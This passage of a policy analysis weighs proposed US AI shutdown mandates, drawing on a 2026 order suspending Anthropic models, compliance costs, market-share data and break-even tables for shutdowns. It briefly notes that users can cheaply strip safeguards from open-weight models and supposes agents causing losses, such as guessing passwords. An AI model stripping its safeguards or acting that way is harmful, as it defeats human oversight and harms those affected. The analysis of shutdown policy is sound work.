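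The objection applies even more strongly to the AI Kill Switch Act, because a developer that published its weights and offered no hosted service would have no shutdown duty. Few companies would give up $500 million in revenue to avoid regulation, but a laboratory with government funding might not need the revenue. The exemption also limits what an order against a hosted model can achieve. If officials withdrew a hosted model because it was too good at hacking, people might be able to download a similar model within a year.

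Lieu answers that closed models are the ones already breaking into other companies' systems. That is a good reason to regulate closed models first, but not to ignore open ones. A better reply is that extending the shutdown duty to open models would not make downloaded copies easier to stop. It would only discourage developers from publishing models, harmless ones as much as dangerous ones. Legislators who want to prevent the release of dangerous weights should regulate release directly.

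### Tests and thresholds before release

Testing before release is the most obvious alternative. Legislators would have most reason to require it for open-weight models, because developers cannot withdraw them later. But the White House's voluntary testing framework of August 2026 exempts open models from US companies, while asking developers of closed models with leading hacking abilities to submit them to the government before release, according to Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*. The exemption may help American developers compete with Chinese ones.

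Senate negotiators want a stronger power. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Blocking the release of a model's weights is feasible, whereas shutting the model down after release is not. A block would also amount to a ban on any model that failed, so the standard would have to be clear and the developer would need a quick appeal.

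Anyone testing an open-weight model would also have to try to remove its safeguards, because users can do so cheaply after release. SB 1047 would have required developers to assess this risk.

Legislators would still have to decide which models need testing. Thresholds based on computing or cost go out of date. Andreessen Horowitz complained that the computing used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year, so a fixed number of operations would soon cover many start-ups. Mowshowitz had the opposite worry about the $100 million cost floor, because the same money buys a more powerful model each year. A threshold based on capability would avoid both problems. A model would meet it if, with its safeguards removed, it would give someone materially more help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack than models that people can already download. Blocking a model that gives no such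 additional help would deprive its users of it without making anyone safer.

Early versions of SB 1047 contained a rough form of this comparison. They exempted a developer from most duties if its model would be no more capable than one that clearly lacked hazardous abilities. The committee removed the exemption in June 2024, partly because developers had to make the judgement before training, when there was no model to test. Judging the model just before release would solve that problem, but evaluators could still miss an ability that users discover later.

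In 2024, House Science Committee Democrats preferred to monitor open-weight models and delay restrictions until risks appeared. Waiting is riskier now that these models are closer to the frontier, because people may have thousands of copies by the time anyone notices a problem. But monitoring can work if officials watch closed models, which usually gain dangerous abilities first. Evaluators would then have at least a couple of months to develop a test for a dangerous ability before an open-weight model had the same ability.

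## Whether shutdown mandates would damage the economy and competition

Critics object on economic grounds that compliance with shutdown mandates is expensive, that the rules favour large companies, that a shutdown disrupts every business that depends on the model, and that customers will move to foreign models or to copies they run themselves. The duty to maintain a shutdown capability is the main source of compliance costs and of any advantage for large developers. The power to order a shutdown causes the disruption and the switching, since customers may leave just because they fear an order. A mandate that costs developers little could therefore still be expensive for everyone else.

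### What compliance would cost, and who would pay

Lawyer Nikki Bhargava thinks few companies would meet the AI Kill Switch Act's revenue threshold, but she still expects opposition to the bill. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, she calls building a shutdown capability "costly and burdensome", though she gives no cost estimate.

The available cost estimates concern the EU AI Act. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that the Act could add as much as 17% to the cost of developing an AI system, or up to €400,000 for some systems. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) uses the same figures to argue that companies will have to automate compliance. Both figures are upper limits, and they cover much more than shutdown, including legal advice and changes to the system. The 17% comes from a 2021 study of a system costing about €170,000, made by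 a company with no compliance procedures in place. There is no reason to think that an off switch costs more when training does, so the percentage is a poor guide to the cost of a shutdown mandate for large models. It would imply $17 million of compliance work for a model that took $100 million of computing.

Developers of hosted models can already stop them, so most of the new spending would go to realistic tests, staff on call at all hours, arrangements with cloud companies and incident reports. If this takes 30 people and $15 million a year, it would use 3% of revenue at the smallest company the bill covers and less than 0.1% at a company that earns $20 billion. Shared standards would narrow the gap because smaller companies would not have to invent their own procedures. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which members of both parties introduced on 15 September, would have the National Institute of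 Standards and Technology write standards for controlling AI agents (McEachran, 2026, *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*).

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are almost certainly large enough to be covered by the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill could also cover a software company that builds a product on someone else's model, if the product earns $500 million a year. Bhargava thinks the bill is aimed at the developers of leading models and "the initial systems builders".

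OpenRouter, a marketplace for hundreds of competing models, shows how high the revenue threshold is. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026) puts its annual revenue at $140 million, less than a third of the $500 million threshold. But OpenRouter keeps only about 5% of what customers pay, which implies that they spend some $2.8 billion a year through it. The bill does not specify whether a middleman's "gross revenue" is its fee or the whole payment. Even if the whole payment counts, OpenRouter might not be covered, because the $500 million has to come from a covered technology and its customers spread their spending over many models.

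### The charge of "regulatory capture"

On 30 November, Amodei published a plan for federal legislation that includes mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators working inside AI companies, and a 60-to-90-day wait before a new model could be used to develop the next. David Sacks called it "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. He argued that big laboratories can absorb the plan's fixed costs, but that it "does not work at all for the long tail of small custom models" that businesses are adopting. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report the exchange in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*.

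Sacks had made the same charge in August, according to Fortune (2026), and others share his worry. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observed in July that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex certification process, which start-ups would find much harder. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) warns that high compliance costs could keep companies that modify other developers' models out of the market, or tempt them to ignore the rules.

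The economic reasoning behind the charge is sound, as the $15 million example shows. However, Sacks was attacking Amodei's plan, and the AI Kill Switch Act works differently. A small custom model would fall outside the Act because its maker would not earn $500 million from it, even if regulators counted the computing that went into the large base model underneath it. The incumbents themselves would pay for the capability duty. The capture argument was stronger against California's vetoed SB 1047, which had no revenue floor, so a start-up could have owed the full duty before it sold anything.

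The revenue floor could still distort competition among larger companies. A developer with $490 million in revenue would be exempt, while one with $500 million would have to comply in full and risk fines of up to $2 million a day. A company approaching the floor might prefer to sell itself to a larger rival that already has a shutdown team. Congress could reduce that incentive by phasing the duty in. The Secretary of Homeland Security could also lower the floor in an annual update. The bill requires the Secretary to consider whether compliance would "unduly burden a small business concern", but not to avoid such a burden.

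VandeHei and Allen give the usual reply to Sacks: small models can be dangerous too, especially ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards. That is a reason to regulate small developers, but it doesn't make regulation cheaper for them. Fortune replies that many industries thrive under safety regulation. Aviation does, but two companies make most of the world's large airliners, so a safe and profitable industry can still be hard to enter.

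The power to order shutdowns may affect competition more than compliance costs do. In June, Commerce stopped Anthropic's two best models while competitors' models kept running, then let Mythos return first to organisations on a government list. The administration also asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained about "the government picking winners and losers for access to AI", according to *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post about the order's effect on Anthropic's market share.

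### What customers lost in June 2026

Legion LegalTech claimed the most serious harm. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* reports that Legion's complaint said it had "lost the latest tool at the centre of its development instantaneously" and that the order was sidelining its engineers. MLex adds that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable and called the model "integral to building and operating its platform". The press reports of the complaint contain no dollar figure. Fable had been on sale for three days, so Legion must have built almost all of its platform with something else, though its engineers may well have lost valuable time.

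The best measurement is in Hua (2026), *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, which used the withdrawal as a natural experiment. Programmers on the website GitHub propose changes to a project through "pull requests", which take effect when someone merges them. Claude's coding tool often records which model helped. Hua used these records to compare 297 developers who had used Fable in its first three days with 8,908 who used an older Anthropic model, Opus 4.8, and never Fable. If losing Fable hurt productivity, the Fable users should have done worse than the others during the suspension and recovered afterwards.

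Suspending Fable barely affected its users' output. They named the model in 82% of their pull requests before the order and in fewer than 1% during the suspension, when three-quarters named Opus 4.8. Access to Fable raised the share of requests merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to 4.3). These developers opened 4.8 requests a day before Fable's release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 after the model returned. Opus 4.8 had scored about 11 points lower than Fable on a well-known coding test, but that gap overstated what most users would lose.

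Merging is a rough measure of productivity. Before Fable's release, this group already got 93% of its requests merged within a week, so a better model had little room to improve the figure. Hua therefore also checked the share merged within an hour, which started at about 74%, and found no change there either, though the estimate was imprecise. In a sample of the requests, 95% of merges were by the person who wrote the change, so a merge shows that the developer was satisfied, not that the code was good. One of Hua's alternative calculations found a significant benefit of 3.6 points from Fable. The study also covers only public programming work. It is good evidence that most coders could manage for 18 days with the next-best model, but it doesn't show how they would manage if they lost every model at once.

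After Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023, the overall output of experienced Italian developers on GitHub did not change, according to a study that Hua cites. But people used AI in far less of their work then, so the result may not hold now.

Security teams had more reason to miss the models. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, wrote that an early version of Mythos had helped the Firefox team fix 271 bugs in a single release. Elly Rostoum, in an essay for CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, argues that the order hurt defenders because they find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day. Both make a plausible case that defenders lost something, but neither shows how many fixes the order delayed or whether any attack succeeded as a result.

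Judging by Krikorian's own numbers, the delay may have been modest for many projects. By late May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects, which had patched only 97 of the flaws (6%). He says the scarce resource is people who can sort and fix the bugs. Maintainers with such a backlog could keep working for 18 days without new bug reports, though they would have lost the model's help in writing patches.

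Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write in *Sovereign by necessity?* that business and government users in allied countries lost access without any contractual remedy. They add that ordinary continuity plans had not covered this risk, because a provider cannot repair an outage that the law requires. Cloud contracts typically offer a credit on the next bill after a failure but exclude events outside the provider's control, which would normally include a government order. Fable also returned on worse terms, with a cap on weekly use and a switch to pay-as-you-go credits after 7 July, according to *Quantitative Analysis*.

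### Anthropic's share of the market

*Quantitative Analysis* argues from token traffic on OpenRouter that Anthropic lost customers because of the order. Between the week of Fable's launch and the end of June, Anthropic's share of that traffic fell from 20.7% to 17.6%, while the Chinese company Z.ai's rose from zero to 6.7%.

| Developer | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 23–29 June | Change over the last two columns |
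| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.6% | −3.1 points |
| Z.ai | 0% | 0% | 6.7% | +6.7 |
| MiniMax | 12.0% | 15.6% | 11.3% | −4.3 |
| Tencent | 13.6% | 13.2% | 10.6% | −2.6 |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 22.1% | −2.4 |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.3% | −1.4 |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.5% | +1.6 |

The table does not support such a confident conclusion. About half of Anthropic's loss of share only reversed its gain from Fable's launch. MiniMax, which was under no order, lost more share than Anthropic over the same fortnight, and Google, Tencent and DeepSeek also lost share. The more likely cause is Z.ai's release on 16 June of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, at about a tenth of Fable's price. Anthropic's traffic on OpenRouter fell by about 5%, from 5.95 trillion tokens a week to 5.63 trillion, and many of its customers buy from it directly and don't appear in the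 data. The research firm Forrester thought the direct loss was limited because businesses had not had time to integrate Fable.

Some predictions about the wider industry were too pessimistic. In late June, a critic named Khan told Politico that the administration's actions amounted to "an almost complete moratorium on new releases" and would soon hurt companies' earnings (The Next Web, 2026). Anthropic alone released four new models between 30 June and 28 September.

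### Comparison with the CrowdStrike outage

The June order interrupted a product that was three days old, so the outage of 19 July 2024 is a better guide to what a sudden failure can cost. That day, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Parametrix, which insures against technology failures, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights.

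CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then the computers could not start properly, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. A company that loses a hosted model still has working computers. It can often send its requests to another model, and service resumes when the developer switches the original back on. A shutdown should therefore cost much less per affected business than the CrowdStrike outage did.

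The comparison becomes less reassuring as companies hand more work to agents. If an airline's agents rebook passengers and assign crews, and nobody remembers how to do this without them, losing the model could ground flights even though every computer works. A shutdown order might also last far longer than 78 minutes. The CrowdStrike outage suggests that the damage depends less on which product fails than on whether its users have a backup.

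### Switching to Chinese and self-run models

Critics predict that customers who fear another order will choose models that Washington cannot withdraw. American businesses on OpenRouter were already choosing such models months before June. Quartz (2026) reports that Chinese models' share of these businesses' tokens rose from 4.5% in the first half of 2025 to more than 30% in every week from 8 February 2026, with a peak of 46%. By the summer of 2026, the share was about 60% (eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter*). Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places on the marketplace in July.

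Price explains most of this shift. An analyst at OpenRouter told reporters that open Chinese models cost 60% to 90% less than the leading American ones. Sacra also attributes the shift to developers using cheaper models for easier tasks. The order may have added to the trend, but it cannot be the main cause because the trend started four months before it.

Token shares also overstate how much business American companies have lost. If Chinese models handle 60% of tokens at a quarter of the price of American ones, they bring in about 27% of the revenue. OpenRouter's customers are unusual too, since people use a marketplace to switch between models. Ramp, which tracks companies' spending, found that 6.1% of businesses that pay for AI paid for platforms that serve open and Chinese models in July, up from 4.5% in January (Fortune (2026)). That is steady growth from a low base, and those two figures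 show no sign of a rush after June.

Switching to a Chinese model does not always protect a customer from shutdown orders. A customer that uses the model through an American cloud provider still depends on a company that the US government can give orders to. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that China has its own export controls and could restrict future models. Only a copy on the customer's own hardware, which the customer has to buy and maintain, is safe from both governments.

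Switching can also mean using a weaker tool. In July, British and American government evaluators tested Kimi K3, then the most capable open-weight model, on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models, with their safeguards turned off for the test, achieved it on about 20 of the flaws. A programmer could switch to Kimi K3 with little loss, but it would be much less useful to a security team that needed to know whether a flaw was exploitable.

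Governments may react more strongly than businesses. Woodward and Rogoyski report that, after the order, President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the order "an effective advertisement for nations to develop their own sovereign AI alternatives". Neither statement shows that a government changed its spending. Europe and India had both begun their own AI efforts before the order. India approved a national AI programme of about $1.25 billion in March 2024, and the European Commission announced €20 billion for very large AI computing centres in February 2025.

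Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI to satellite navigation. The United States degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe, despite being a close ally, was unwilling to depend on a promise of access and developed Galileo, while Russia restored GLONASS and China created BeiDou. Together they spent tens of billions of dollars. The comparison helps explain why countries would want their own AI, but leading models are harder to sustain than a navigation system. A navigation system is finished once the satellites are up, while the cost of training a leading model at least doubles every year, and the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that most countries cannot keep up. They recommend running open-weight models on domestic servers, pooling resources with neighbours and negotiating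 guarantees of access.

Sacks defended the order the day after it took effect. But by the end of June he was warning that restricting access to the best American models could undercut the United States in its race with China, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

A statute might frighten foreign customers less than the June order did, because they could read the conditions for a shutdown in advance. But the AI Kill Switch Act would reassure them only a little, because its conditions are vague and it makes no special provision for allies.

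### When a shutdown pays for itself

Whether a shutdown is worth its cost depends heavily on the size of the danger. Suppose, for illustration, that shutting down a widely used model costs $20 million a day for 18 days, or $360 million in total. The shutdown is worthwhile if the harm it would avert, multiplied by the chance that the alarm is right, exceeds $360 million. The break-even chance is therefore $360 million divided by the harm.

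| Harm the measure would avert | Full shutdown, 18 days ($360 million) | Full shutdown, 2 days ($40 million) | Slowing the model, 18 days at $1 million a day ($18 million) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100 million | Never pays | 40% | 18% |
| $1 billion | 36% | 4% | 1.8% |
| $10 billion | 3.6% | 0.4% | 0.18% |

If the threatened damage were $100 million, the bill's threshold, the long shutdown would cost more than it saved even if officials were certain the harm was coming. If the threatened damage were $10 billion, the shutdown would be worth ordering as long as the alarm had more than a 3.6% chance of being right. The shutdown would also cost more than it saved at the bill's other threshold, ten deaths. American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million when they weigh a rule's costs and benefits, so preventing ten deaths is worth about $130 million. The long shutdown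 would have to prevent 28 deaths to break even.

The thresholds are therefore a poor guide to how long a shutdown should last. They also measure past damage, while that decision depends on future damage. An agent that has caused $100 million in losses may or may not cause more.

The table's percentages apply if the measure would prevent all of the harm, and they double if it would prevent only half. Twenty million dollars a day is about what a company earning $7.3 billion a year from the model would lose in sales, but some of that money would go to competitors, so the economy as a whole would lose less. Hua's results suggest that customers with a good substitute lose little, but the $20 million figure leaves out damage to customers without one.

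The break-even point should be well above 3.6% for a government that expects to use the power more than once. If officials acted on every alarm with a 3.6% chance of being right, they would be wrong about 27 times for each time they were right, and the mistakes would cost $9.7 billion. Customers would have moved to copies that nobody can shut down long before officials made that many mistakes.

Software that spreads by itself can realistically cause harm on the scale of $10 billion. In May 2017, a program called WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers, including many in British hospitals. It checked a particular web address before spreading, and when a researcher registered that address, most of the spread stopped. NotPetya, which appeared a month later, had no such remote switch, and the White House put the damage at about $10 billion. Neither program was AI, but the two cases show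 the value of being able to stop software that is already running. Woodward and Rogoyski cite the International Monetary Fund's 2024 finding that extreme losses from cyber incidents had quadrupled in size since 2017.

### Making shutdowns cheaper

Graduated measures, such as slowing a model before shutting it down, improve the cost-benefit calculation more than better forecasts could. If slowing a model cost $1 million a day, it would be worth doing in response to an 18% chance of a $100 million loss, provided that slowing it was enough to prevent the loss. It might be enough for an agent that needs thousands of attempts to guess a password, but not for one that already has the password.

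Falling back to an earlier model worked well in June, when most of the work Hua tracked moved to Opus 4.8 within a day. The AI Kill Switch Act would have the Secretary consider requiring this option, but it does not oblige developers to keep an older model running, and they regularly retire old models to free up computing power. The older model would also need enough spare capacity to take on all the displaced users at once. If the fault came from training that both models shared, the older one might have to go offline as well.

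Customers can also prepare for a shutdown. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) notes that a company could avoid interruption if it had a second system ready to take over immediately. The company would have to test its prompts and software on another developer's model, and repeat the tests whenever either model changed. A bank can afford that more easily than a ten-person firm, the kind that critics of regulation want to protect. But much of this spending is worthwhile even without a mandate from Congress, because hosted models also fail for ordinary reasons.

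A backup model should come from a different developer and ideally run on a different cloud. TechRepublic reports that nearly 200 American start-ups have urged the US government not to ban Chinese open-weight models, warning that broad restrictions could raise costs and reduce competition. A ban would also remove some of the cheapest backups when a shutdown law would make backups more important.
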